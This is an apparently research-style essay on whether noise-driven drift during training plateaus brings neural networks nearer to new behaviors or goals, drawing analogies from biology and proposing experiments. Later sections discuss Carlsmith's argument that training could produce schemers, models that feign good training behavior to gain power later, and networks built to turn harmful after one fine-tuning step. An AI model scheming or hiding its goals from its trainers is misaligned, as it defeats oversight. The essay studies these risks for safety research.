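Two networks that differ only in their random seeds can end training with different abilities. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers it had already seen once. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded. At smaller sizes, some runs never learned the task, and the others learned it at very different times.

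The difference comes from attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier words to use. Just before the ability appeared, several attention heads learned to attend to the right earlier words. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the checkpoint before it, the earlier checkpoint gained much of the ability. It therefore already had most of what it needed, but it usually came only 1,000 steps earlier, so the experiment does not show how near the model was to the ability earlier in training.

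Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, with few in between.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights, then trained it further on news text mixed with exam questions. They repeated this 80 times with different random weights. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the data, some copies scored near zero because they did not give valid answers, while others scored at least 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing. With 5 percent, most copies failed, and with more than 20 percent, all learned the format. The split remained when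 they measured loss instead of accuracy, so pass-or-fail scoring does not fully explain it. Because these copies all shared the same lower layers, independently trained models might vary more.

When runs split this way, the average amount of fine-tuning needed may not describe any actual network, so experimenters should show every network's result. If half of all runs acquire an ability, two runs that differ only in their seeds will have different outcomes half the time. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of how common an ability is. If five of the ten acquire it, the true share could be from about 19 to 81 percent.

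Variation between seeds shows that chance affects which abilities a network acquires, but it is not evidence of drift. The seeds set the initial weights as well as the order of the data, so two networks may end up different because they started with different weights. To isolate what happens on a plateau, an experimenter can continue training several copies of one checkpoint, each with a different data order.

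### Telling drift from slow hidden progress

During a plateau, the amount of fine-tuning needed to reach the target behavior may fall simply because the network is slowly learning something that has not yet noticeably affected its loss. For example, Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning revealed differences between checkpoints before the ability appeared in ordinary tests.

The two-weight network can show hidden progress as well as drift. Suppose it starts at (0.01, 0.01) and has to learn to return its input. The loss is half the squared error, and the inputs have an average square of 1. As the weights grow from 0.01 to 0.1, the loss falls by only 2 percent, from 0.500 to 0.490, which could easily disappear in evaluation noise. Meanwhile, the logarithm of the weights rises at an almost constant rate. The training time left before the output reaches half its correct size, measured as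 the number of steps times the learning rate, falls from 4.6 to 2.3.

The gradient drives this movement slowly. When a network drifts from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), the loss is exactly constant, so its gradient does not push the network along the curve. In both cases, the later checkpoint is easier to train toward the target behavior. The logarithm of the weights identifies the first case because it rises steadily before the behavior changes.

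Researchers have found similar measures in small transformers. For example, Gopalani and Hu observed attention changing gradually before the loss dropped. One of their networks, which had to calculate sums over a moving window of numbers, also learned a partial solution during the plateau, getting the easiest outputs right, such as the first, which only requires copying. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) mentions earlier work that found hidden progress measures for parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

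Changing a network's internal features can also reveal progress. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. The researchers could make the generators draw small blue circles by changing their internal features well before the generators did so correctly when asked. If the amount of fine-tuning needed for a behavior falls just as such changes begin to work, learning explains the drop better than drift does.

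Some continuous scores barely change before an ability appears. In the Pythia models, the probability of the correct next word stayed very small until the ability appeared, then jumped between two checkpoints. Plotting the logarithm of the probability might reveal earlier changes, since a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand looks flat on a linear scale. Separating the loss by type of output can also help. When Baherwani and colleagues trained a transformer on an artificial task with 16 outputs, the overall loss had long plateaus and dropped suddenly when the model learned individual outputs.

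An experimenter can combine a progress measure with copies of one checkpoint that continue training on different data orders:

| What happens during the plateau | Expected under hidden progress | Expected under undirected drift |
|---|---|---|
| Progress measure | Rises in nearly all copies | No consistent trend |
| Fine-tuning cost | Falls in nearly all copies | Spreads out, with rises and falls |
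| Effect of larger training batches, which reduce noise | The cost still falls | The spread grows more slowly |

Drift may also have a preferred direction, because training noise can push weights toward flatter regions. A consistent fall in the measured distance to the target behavior therefore does not by itself rule out drift. Comparing batch sizes is more useful here, because larger batches reduce the noise, which should slow a change driven by noise but not one driven by the average gradient.

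Progress measures are hardest to find for the behaviors that matter most to the drift hypothesis. For sums and parity, researchers know what a correct solution looks like and can check how much of it the network has learned, but nobody has a comparable description of a network slowly acquiring a new goal. If the known measures stay flat while later checkpoints need less fine-tuning to reach the target behavior, the network may be drifting, or it may be making progress that those measures do not detect.

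## What drift along flat directions should do to nearness

According to the drift hypothesis, a network on a plateau can come nearer to a behavior it does not yet show. Experiments in biology support something similar for molecules and bacteria. However, theories of gradient noise predict that drift has a preferred direction, and in the two-weight network that direction leads away from the target.

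### Neutral networks in RNA and proteins

An RNA molecule is a chain of nucleotides that folds back on itself. Its sequence is the genotype and its folded shape is the phenotype. In *Continuity in Evolution*, Fontana and Schuster (1998) defined how near one shape is to another by the probability that a mutation turns the first into the second. In their simulations, populations often kept one shape for a long time while their sequences drifted, then changed shape suddenly. Drift mattered because some new shapes were accessible from only a small part of the neutral network, the set of connected sequences that fold into the same shape.

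Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolvability*, compared robustness with the variety of nearby shapes in RNA sequences of 30 nucleotides. Each sequence has 90 neighbors, because any of its 30 nucleotides can change into three others. A sequence is robust if many of its neighbors keep its shape. Among 75,000 sequences, the more robust ones had fewer different shapes next to them, with a rank correlation of −0.64. But across whole neutral networks (connected sequences with the same shape), shapes whose sequences were more robust on average had more different shapes around their networks, with a correlation of 0.55.

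Robust shapes have more variety around them because many more sequences fold into them, and these sequences mostly have different neighbors. Wagner sampled 100 sequences with the same shape and pooled the new shapes next to them. The number of different shapes in the pool was typically 60 percent of the sum of the counts for each sequence. If all 100 sequences had shared the same neighbors, it would have been 1 percent.

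Part of the 0.55 correlation comes from the method. Wagner estimated the variety around a network by multiplying the number of shapes in his sample by how common the original shape was. Common shapes are also more robust, so this estimate contributes to the correlation. His simulations avoid this problem. He started with 500 copies of one sequence, changed one nucleotide in each copy per generation, and replaced any copy that lost the original shape. After ten generations, populations with a common shape had an average of 2,118 other shapes within one mutation, and those with a rare shape had 874. *Evolvability and robustness* (2017) examines how general the idea is by sampling random mappings from genotypes to phenotypes.

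A sequence with access to many new shapes is not necessarily near a particular one. Wagner also chose pairs of shapes at random and counted the mutations that a random walk needed to get from one to the other, rejecting steps that made the shape less like the target. The robustness of the starting sequence was almost uncorrelated with the length of the walk (0.01). The best predictor of length was how common the target shape was, with a correlation of only −0.21. The typical walk passed through 63 other shapes, so the properties of its starting point soon stopped mattering.

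Some shapes are very common. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* reports that, for sequences of 30 nucleotides that use only two of the four kinds, about 10 percent of the shapes account for more than 93 percent of the sequences. Drift would therefore usually bring a molecule next to common shapes. If parameter space is similar, drift might often bring a network next to some new behavior, but rarely next to one that few weight settings produce.

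Bloom, Romero and colleagues (2007), in *Neutral genetic drift can alter promiscuous protein functions, potentially aiding functional evolution*, tested drift in real molecules. They repeatedly mutated a bacterial enzyme and kept every version that converted at least 75 percent as much of one chemical as the original did. Versions above this limit had equal chances of surviving, so no mutation could spread by improving the enzyme. They then measured how well 34 of the resulting enzymes, which had an average of four amino acid changes each, worked on five other chemicals that had played no part in the selection.

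Some activities had risen almost fourfold, and others had fallen by as much. For three of the five chemicals, the results were centered on the original enzyme's activity, so drift was about as likely to reduce the activity as to increase it. For another, most of the drifted enzymes were more active than the original. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to the original being unusually poor at this reaction, so that most neutral mutations improved it. Undirected drift therefore moves a property toward its typical value on the neutral network. Applied to an artificial network, this would mean drift brings it nearer to a behavior mainly if it starts unusually far away.

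### Replaying the evolution of citrate use

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. In 1988, researchers started 12 almost identical populations in a medium with a little glucose and a lot of citrate. They froze samples every 500 generations and could later revive them. By generation 31,500, one population contained bacteria that could use the citrate. According to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, none of the other 11 populations had gained the ability by generation 70,000.

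Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, compared two explanations for how bacteria evolved the ability to use citrate. The ability might require a very rare mutation that was equally likely at any time, or earlier mutations might have made it easier to evolve. To find out, they revived bacteria from different generations that could not yet use citrate and gave them another chance to evolve the ability.

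They did this in three experiments. In the first, 72 populations evolved under the original conditions for about 3,700 generations. In the second, the researchers spread about 390 million cells on each of 340 plates that contained citrate as the only food, and waited 59 days. The third used 2,800 plates, with 10 to 20 billion cells on each, for 45 days. The table combines the results for each generation from Blount's *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011).

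| Generation of the revived bacteria | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| 20,000 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 200 |
| 25,000 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 200 |
| 27,000 or 27,500 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 200 |
| 28,000 to 30,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 600 |
| 30,500 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 30 | not tested |
| 31,000 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 200 |
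| 31,500 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 200 |
| 32,000 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 30 | 2 of 200 |
| 32,500 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 200 |
| Total | 4 of 72 | 5 of 340 | 8 of 2,800 |

None of the 852 replays that began before generation 20,000 evolved citrate use, but 17 of the other 2,360 did. Blount and his coauthors tested whether these successes came from later generations than chance would predict, and found p-values of 0.0085, 0.0007 and 0.08 for the three experiments and below 0.0001 for all three together. At least one mutation that made citrate use easier to evolve must therefore have been present by generation 20,000.

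The size of this effect is much less certain. When seven late strains that had already produced citrate users in a replay were tested again, only two of 280 cultures produced them, a rate of about 6.6 × 10⁻¹³ mutations per cell per generation (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 × 10⁻¹³ to 24 × 10⁻¹³). The original strain never produced any, so its rate has only an upper limit, 3.6 × 10⁻¹³.

Another mutation, which restores the ability to use the sugar arabinose, occurred at the same rate in the original and late strains, to within 1 percent, so the late strains did not simply mutate faster. Comparisons of checkpoints need a similar control.

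In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) later found how the ability arose. The bacteria already had a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. A duplication placed a copy of the gene next to a DNA sequence that switched it on. When the researchers gave the original strain many copies of this arrangement, the strain grew poorly on citrate. A late strain from the branch that had evolved citrate use grew much better with the same addition, so the effect of the duplication depended on earlier mutations.

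Three branches of the population had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before citrate use appeared. In the replays, 8 of 37 strains from the branch that had evolved it succeeded, compared with 4 of 152 from the other two. Blount and colleagues inferred at least two enabling mutations, one before the branches separated and another in the successful branch. The replayed bacteria activated the gene in several ways, so they did not all need the same final mutation.

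The experiment shows that a lineage's history can bring it nearer to an ability before the ability appears, but not that drift was responsible. The bacteria were also under selection and kept getting better at growing on glucose, so the enabling mutations may have spread because they helped with this. The corresponding case in a neural network would be a checkpoint whose loss was still falling.

Conditions also affect how hard it is to evolve citrate use. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, write that the absence of further cases in the long-term experiment makes citrate use look contingent. *E. coli* in other experiments has evolved it through equivalent mutations. These cases weaken the claim that the ability needs one particular history, but they do not explain why late strains did better than early ones in replays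 under the same conditions.

### How noise moves a network along a valley

Gradient noise can push the weights consistently in one direction along a valley of equal loss, as the two-weight network shows, whereas random mutations do not favor any particular new behavior.

Suppose that the network should return its input, which is always 1, but each training label has a random error of +0.1 or −0.1. Let a be the learning rate multiplied by the difference between the label and the output. One step of gradient descent changes the weights to

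w₁ + aw₂ and w₂ + aw₁.

The difference between their squares then becomes

(1 − a²)(w₁² − w₂²).

Every label error makes the weights more equal in size, because a² is positive whether the label is too high or too low. The random errors mostly cancel in the output, but their effects on the imbalance between the weights add up. These effects vanish only if the steps are infinitely small.

With a learning rate of 0.01, a² averages at least 0.000001, so the imbalance halves in at most about 700,000 steps. A network that started at (10, 0.1) would then be near (7.07, 0.14), and its distance to the nearest setting that doubles the input would have risen from 0.10 to 0.14. With further training, the weights would approach (1, 1), where the distance is 0.59, so drift moves this network farther from doubling.

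The network also becomes harder to retrain, because w₁² + w₂², which determines the effect of a gradient step, falls fiftyfold along the way. The same sum determines how steep the sides of the valley are. Noise keeps pushing the weights off the valley floor, which raises the loss more where the sides are steep. On average, the corrections that follow move the weights toward flatter parts of the valley.

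Three papers prove versions of this result for larger networks trained with random errors in their labels. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied networks that fit their training data exactly. They found that the noise acts like a penalty on the average of

‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

over the training inputs xᵢ. Here ∇f(xᵢ) contains the rate at which each weight changes the network's output on xᵢ. For the two-weight network, this penalty is w₁² + w₂².

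*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) proved that SGD with label noise approaches stationary points of the loss plus a flatness penalty. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) described how the weights drift along the valley when the learning rate η is very small. With label noise, they move in the direction that most reduces the total curvature of the loss. This drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps, so reducing the learning rate tenfold makes it about 100 times slower.

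For squared error, the penalty also bears directly on fine-tuning, because a small gradient step on x changes the output on x more when ‖∇f(x)‖² is larger. Drift toward flatness therefore tends to make a network respond less to further training on its original training inputs.

#### When the two-weight result may not apply

The target behavior may involve inputs that are not in the training data. Suppose the two-weight network has a third weight, v = 1, and outputs w₂v on a special input that never occurs in training. The training loss doesn't depend on v, so v stays at 1. As noise moves w₁ and w₂ from (10, 0.1) toward (1, 1), the output on the special input rises from 0.1 toward 1. If the target behavior is an output of at least 2, the distance to it falls from 1.28 to 0.59.

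The same drift can thus move a network nearer to one behavior and farther from another. A pass-or-fail test for outputs of at least 2 would not detect the change on the special input, but a continuous score would. Experimenters looking for drift toward a harmful behavior therefore need continuous scores on inputs unlike the training data.

The distance measure matters as well, since drift along the original curve does not change the distance to doubling in percentage terms.

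Other parts of training can also have a stronger effect than noise. Weight decay shrinks large weights by a larger absolute amount than small ones. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.01, it would halve the imbalance in about 3,500 steps, compared with up to 700,000 for label noise. It would also shift the output slightly, so the loss would not stay exactly constant. The simple calculation does not cover Adam, which rescales gradients.

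The theorems assume that a model has almost reached a set of minima, and large language models usually haven't. Their errors never disappear, because the next word is often uncertain, so they have a lasting source of noise. But their average gradient may still be reducing the loss and changing the curvature. In SmolLM3, Rofin and colleagues found that sensitivity to random weight changes stayed about constant while the learning rate was constant. If noise was making the model flatter, either something else canceled the effect or it was too small to detect.

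### How far the comparison with evolution goes

A population can drift in a consistent direction even though mutation is random. Wagner explains that large populations on a neutral network gather at robust genotypes, because fragile ones lose more of their offspring to harmful mutations. Very small populations instead wander over the network at random. A noisy training run tends to move toward flat regions, so in this respect it can resemble a large population more than a small one, even though it has only one set of weights.

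A population can test many neighboring genotypes at once. Each population in the citrate experiment initially reached about 500 million cells a day, and over 30,000 generations it probably tried every typical single mutation many times. A training run has only one current position and follows the gradient there. A useful network may be a short distance away, but training will not find it if the loss first rises in that direction. The gradient also will not favor a new goal that gives exactly the same training loss. Being near such a goal matters only if noise carries the network to it or later training rewards it.

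A single network can still pass near many behaviors in succession. In Wagner's simulations, even populations of ten, which usually contained only one genotype, encountered more new shapes over time when their own shape was robust. But such a population also moves away from shapes it was near earlier. A network drifting at random could likewise come near a target behavior and move away again before any training rewards it.

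According to *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, for a system to be both robust and evolvable, its neutral networks must be well connected and extend across much of the space of genotypes. Artificial neural networks often have long connected valleys, but a long valley may offer little variety. Swapping two neurons gives a point with the same neighboring functions at the same distances, and rescaling weights keeps the same neighboring functions but changes their distances. Only movement that changes the network's answers outside the training data can lead to a greater variety of behaviors, much as different RNA sequences with the same shape can lead to a greater variety of shapes.

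The RNA and protein experiments mostly show that drift changes which new phenotypes or activities are accessible, not that it usually brings a particular target nearer. They therefore make it plausible that drift can bring a network near some unexpected behavior, but give much less reason to expect it to approach a specific target.

### The local learning coefficient

If noise pushes networks toward flatter regions, an experimenter may want to track how flat a checkpoint's surroundings are. The local learning coefficient does this by measuring how quickly the volume of nearby good settings shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which applies to models in which many parameter settings can give the same function. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use the result that for a small allowed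 increase ε, this volume is approximately

V(ε) ≈ cε^λ(ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where λ is the learning coefficient, c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity.

For a round bowl with two weights, the coefficient λ is 1 and m = 1, so allowing 100 times less extra loss reduces the area of good settings by a factor of 100. For a valley that is curved in one direction and flat in the other, λ = ½, so the same change reduces the area by only a factor of 10. A lower λ therefore means that more combinations of weight changes leave the loss almost unchanged. In a bowl with d weights and no flat directions, λ = d/2.

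Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a language model. The usual estimate comes from noisy training steps near the checkpoint, with an added force that pulls the weights back toward it:

λ̂ = nβ(average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint).

Here n is the number of training examples and β controls the amount of noise. A clearly curved direction adds about ½ to the estimate, and a flat one adds almost nothing. The estimate also depends on the strength of the pull and the number of steps. If the checkpoint is not at a minimum, the noisy steps may reach a lower loss, which can make the estimate negative.

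Urdshals and colleagues compared such estimates with how well Pythia models tolerate compression, using training checkpoints of models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with larger estimated coefficients tended to be harder to compress. For compression that stores each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear for much of training. Nobody knows the true coefficients of large transformers, so this relationship is useful evidence that the estimates capture something real. An experimenter who uses the coefficient to compare checkpoints can therefore use compression as a separate check.

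Neither measurement shows how near a checkpoint is to a target behavior. In the two-weight network, λ = ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The valley is about seven times narrower at the second point, but this changes the constant c, not the exponent λ. The distance to doubling also differs about sixfold between the two points without affecting λ.

The same problem affects the fragile networks that Bakman and colleagues built. Their invertible matrices map every point near the original network to a point near the fragile one with the same function. This can stretch or squeeze volume by a constant factor, but it leaves the true learning coefficient unchanged. A single gradient step can make the fragile network misbehave while the original stays safe, even though their coefficients are equal. Finite-noise estimates might differ, because they also depend on the width of the valley.

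The coefficient also describes only the loss used to calculate it. For a language model, this is normally the loss on ordinary text, so the coefficient doesn't show which nearby networks answer harmful requests. If two checkpoints have the same loss but clearly different coefficients, the network has probably done more than move along a uniform valley, and an experimenter should look for hidden progress. The network could have moved toward the target behavior or away from it, so the experimenter still has to measure nearness separately.

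## Testing whether drift brings a network next to an unreachable goal

According to the drift hypothesis, a little further training on a late checkpoint can produce a goal that training could not have produced from an early checkpoint. To test this, an experimenter has to define "could not" and decide how to recognize a goal.

### What "unreachable" can mean

Choose a family 𝓕 of fine-tuning procedures and a budget of B steps, with the same care as for any measurement of fine-tuning cost. Started from a checkpoint θ, each procedure A enters the target set T within the budget in some share of its runs, depending on the random seed. The largest of these shares is the checkpoint's reach probability:

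R(θ) = max P(A enters T within B steps from θ) over all A in 𝓕.

The goal is operationally unreachable from θ if R(θ) is below a small limit, such as 1 percent.

No experiment can show that a goal is absolutely unreachable, because a procedure outside the family tested might succeed. If a reference model with the goal exists, replacing the network's weights with the reference model's always reaches the goal in one step, so the family has to exclude such shortcuts. To test the drift hypothesis, the family should contain the kinds of training that a developer might plausibly do next.

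Even within the family, failures are weak evidence. If 20 runs of a procedure all fail, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 consecutive failures.

### Why a goal is harder to score than a behavior

An experimenter can count refusals but cannot identify a model's goal from any single reply, because different goals can lead to the same action. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a section of his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith imagines a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins during a round of training. If every gold object in training is a coin, a model whose goal is to collect coins behaves identically to one whose goal is to collect anything made of gold.

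The two models would act differently in a room that contained gold rings. To identify a goal, an experimenter therefore needs many situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different actions. The result depends on which candidates the experimenter considers. A network may also have no consistent goal, only habits that worked in training. For most goals, the experimenter can only estimate which networks belong to the target set.

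Errors in that estimate can shrink the measured difference between checkpoints and make an unreachable goal look reachable. Suppose it correctly flags 80 percent of the networks that have the goal and wrongly flags 10 percent of those that don't. If 10 percent of probe runs from the early checkpoint and 40 percent from the late one really produce the goal, the measured shares will be 17 and 38 percent, a difference of 21 points instead of 30. If no early run produces the goal, the measured share will still be 10 percent.

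An experimenter can estimate these error rates by training some networks in situations where the candidate goals lead to different behavior, so that each network's goal is known, and then scoring the networks without using that knowledge. This is much easier in a simple game than in a language model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes goal formation in language models as understudied.

### The nearest-goal argument

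Carlsmith's "nearest max-reward goal" argument is one reason to care which goals are near a network. It concerns schemers, models that perform well in training as a way to gain power later. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on randomly chosen batches of examples. The argument has three premises:

1. When a model first understands its own situation, including that it is in training, its goal probably earns less than the maximum reward.
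2. By then the model knows enough to seek high reward strategically, if it had a goal that made this worthwhile.
3. The easiest way for SGD to raise the reward to its maximum is to turn the model into a schemer.

The conclusion is that SGD will do so. Carlsmith uses "nearest" goal to mean the one that SGD would produce, roughly the one in the direction where reward rises most steeply. This kind of nearness is more like the amount of fine-tuning needed to reach a goal than like distance in parameter space.

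The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Carlsmith supports it by noting that very many long-term goals would motivate scheming, so one of them is likely to be close to whatever goal the model has. He compares this to a man who lives within ten miles of ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones. If the restaurants are scattered independently, the nearest has a 91 percent chance of being Chinese. But if the Chinese restaurants are all in one district, their number matters much less. Carlsmith concedes that schemers' goals may be clustered like this, since a model that cares only about the current episode would need a longer time horizon to acquire any of them.

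He also considers three objections:

- SGD moves in small steps, and each step has to raise the reward. Caring about gold coins forever might make a model scheme, but caring about them for slightly longer than one episode might gain it nothing.
- Earlier training has already pushed the model toward the intended goal. A model that wants round gold objects needs only a small correction to want gold coins.
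- A model's goal may be spread over many habits and rules of thumb. Redirecting all of them toward long-term power would then take more work than improving them slightly.

Carlsmith thinks the argument fails if small steps toward scheming bring no benefit. He is not confident that such steps are useless, so the argument still adds to his worry about schemers. The argument is conceptual, and no experiment has measured which goals are nearest in his sense.

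The argument holds without drift, because a model that earns less than the maximum reward still has a gradient to follow. Drift would matter by changing the starting point, since two checkpoints with equal reward could have different nearest goals. Because the objection about small steps also applies here, the probes should include both training that rewards only results and training on demonstrations of the goal, which supplies a gradient that ordinary training might lack.

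### The closest existing tests

No preprint appears to have tested whether drift brings a neural network next to a goal it could not reach before. The closest experiment used evolving computer programs. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) adapted the method of the citrate replays in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*. They evolved 1,000 populations of 500 short programs for 200 generations. The programs had to classify a number as small, large or neither, and only three populations produced a perfect solution. Ferguson and Lalejini then restarted each of these three populations 100 times from every generation before its solution, using different random seeds, and recorded how many restarts succeeded.

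In one population, the best score had been stuck at 75 percent of the training cases since generation 28. Restarts from generation 38 succeeded 1 percent of the time, and restarts from generation 39 succeeded 40 percent of the time, although the best score was still 75 percent. In a second population, the success rate jumped from 5 to 62 percent just as the best score rose from 75 to 76 percent. In the third, the success rate fell for a time and rose sharply only just before the solution appeared.

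The first population shows that the chance of reaching an outcome can rise fortyfold while the best score stays constant, but not that drift caused the rise. The method for choosing parents rewards programs for solving individual cases, so selection can change a population even when its best total score doesn't move. The dominant lineage had no mutation at the crucial step, so the change was probably elsewhere in the population. A neural network in training has no such population. Ferguson and Lalejini also chose these populations because they succeeded, which guaranteed that the success rate would rise at some point. To test for drift, researchers have to choose networks without knowing what they will later do.

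*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) applied one small intervention to 114 checkpoints of transformers that were learning to add numbers modulo 97. Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps and compared the result with an otherwise identical continuation with unchanged weight decay, repeating this three times per checkpoint with different batches. Stable differences between checkpoints accounted for 93 percent of the variance in the response that came from either checkpoints or repetition after 500 steps, and 53 percent after 2,000 steps.

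The responses were therefore reproducible and differed between checkpoints with similar training loss and weight size. But Truong grouped the checkpoints by those two quantities, not test loss, so some checkpoints in the same group visibly differed in performance. He also measured a change in loss rather than a new behavior.

When comparing learning-rate schedules, Zhang and colleagues also looked at every pair of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest advantage in alignment score. This advantage shrank steadily as they scored the models on more questions, so much of it was probably evaluation noise. This is mild evidence against large hidden differences, at least for adapters trained on one dataset.

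### An experiment on drift

A direct test could use small networks that play a simple game in which two goals earn the same reward during training:

1. Train ten networks from different random starting weights until each reaches a plateau, and save an early checkpoint of each.
2. Make four copies of every early checkpoint and treat each copy differently for the same number of steps. One continues ordinary training. One trains with more noise, from smaller batches or random errors in the reward. One trains without batch noise, using the gradient averaged over a large fixed set of episodes. The experimenter moves the fourth along flat directions by hand.
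3. Give the three copies that are still training the same short final stretch of ordinary training, because extra noise can raise the loss.
4. Check that each result matches its early checkpoint in loss, general ability and target score, and report how many do not.
5. Apply the same probes with the same budget to the early checkpoint and its four successors, using 20 random seeds each.

This takes 1,000 runs for every procedure in the family. Ferguson and Lalejini suggest locating a sudden change with fewer runs by testing widely spaced checkpoints first, then filling in the intervals where the success rate changes. In their experiment, later restarts had fewer generations left, but a test of nearness should give every checkpoint the same amount of training.

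#### Moving the weights by hand

The fourth copy separates what flat directions make possible from what training noise does. Besides swapping neurons or rescaling weights, the experimenter can look for moves that preserve only the outputs on training inputs. To find one, let J be the matrix of rates at which each weight changes each output on a sample of training inputs. Draw a random step ε and remove the part that would change those outputs:

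δ = ε − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jε.

Since Jδ = 0, a small step along δ leaves the sampled outputs almost unchanged but can change outputs on other inputs. Repeating such steps, and bringing the loss back down when it rises, produces an artificial drift of any chosen length.

The experimenter should test both kinds of move, because they may have different effects. *Degenerate neutrality creates evolvable fitness landscapes* reports a similar contrast in simulated fleets of vehicles. Adding exact duplicates of vehicles enlarged the neutral network but hardly increased the number of new phenotypes within reach, while adding vehicles whose abilities only partly overlapped increased that number greatly. *Evolving Graphs with Semantic Neutral Drift* (2018) provides a precedent for imposing drift. It applies changes that preserve function to the active parts of evolving programs, though it describes the value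 of neutral drift as controversial in that field.

Moving weights by hand can also damage a network's ability to learn without affecting its loss. *Exact Network Surgery* (2026) compares three ways of adding a new block to the same network. The three versions had nearly the same loss over 600 steps of training, but in one the gradient for the new block stayed at exactly zero. Experimenters should therefore check that gradients still reach all parts of a network after they move its weights.

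#### Checking that the probe works

If the probes find no difference, they may simply be too weak. The experiment therefore needs some networks that are known to be near the target. Bakman and colleagues built such networks by minimizing

L(θ; good replies) + L(θ − η∇L(θ; harmless data); bad replies).

The first term keeps the present behavior good, and the second makes bad behavior likely after one training step on harmless data. If the probes don't show that these networks are nearer to the bad behavior than ordinary ones are, then a negative result for drift is only weak evidence that drift doesn't bring a network near it. The probes must include the harmless data used in the construction, because training on other data may not produce the bad behavior.

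Truong's experiment shows why the size of the known effect matters. He tested whether 15 measurements of a checkpoint's weights, features and gradients could identify checkpoints from other runs that would respond similarly. The measurements improved the matches by 16.1 percent, but 30 percent of placebo versions did as well or better. When he added an artificial signal, the test detected it reliably only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the signal he had measured in the real data. The test therefore rules out a strong signal but would probably have missed one as weak as the one he measured.

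### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows how the share of successful probe runs should change from the early checkpoint to each of its successors.

| Treatment | Drift brings the goal nearer | Drift takes the goal farther away | Drift has no effect on nearness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Rises | Falls | No change |
| More noise | Rises further | Falls further | No change |
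| No batch noise | Little or no rise | Little or no fall | No change |
| Movement by hand | Rises | Falls | No change |

The second column would fit theories in which noise pushes networks toward flatter regions, where they respond less to further training. However, if the early checkpoint cannot reach the goal, its success rate is already about zero and cannot drop. Testing for a drop therefore requires a second, easier target that the early checkpoint reaches in about half of the runs.

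The treatments may also disagree. If moving the network by hand along the flat directions brings it nearer to the goal but adding noise does not, then points nearer to the goal exist along those directions, but training does not drift to them. That would count against the hypothesis as a description of real training.

Undirected drift might move some networks nearer the goal and others farther away without changing the average success rate. Suppose that 10 percent of probe runs succeed from every early checkpoint, and that later the rate is 20 percent for half of the networks and zero for the rest. The average is still 10 percent, but with 20 runs per network, the variance in the number of successes across networks rises from 1.8 to 5.6. An experimenter should therefore compare the spread between networks as well as the average. A spread that grows faster with more noise would support a weaker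 form of the hypothesis, in which drift sometimes brings a network next to a new goal.

### How many runs and how many networks

Suppose that 2 of 20 probe runs succeed from an early checkpoint and 8 of 20 from a late one. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the true success rates are equal. The two-sided p-value is about 0.065, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. One more late success would lower it to about 0.031 and make the result significant. If no early run succeeds, five late successes are enough, with a p-value of 0.047.

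With twenty runs per checkpoint, the test can easily miss a large effect. If the true success rates are 10 and 40 percent, it gives a p-value below 0.05 only about half the time.

All 40 runs also share one network's history, so they are not independent evidence about drift in general. Pooling runs from several networks does not solve this. Suppose nine of ten networks have 2 successes in 20 runs at both checkpoints, while the tenth goes from 2 to 20. The pooled count rises from 20 to 38 successes out of 200, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.02, although only one network's success count changed.

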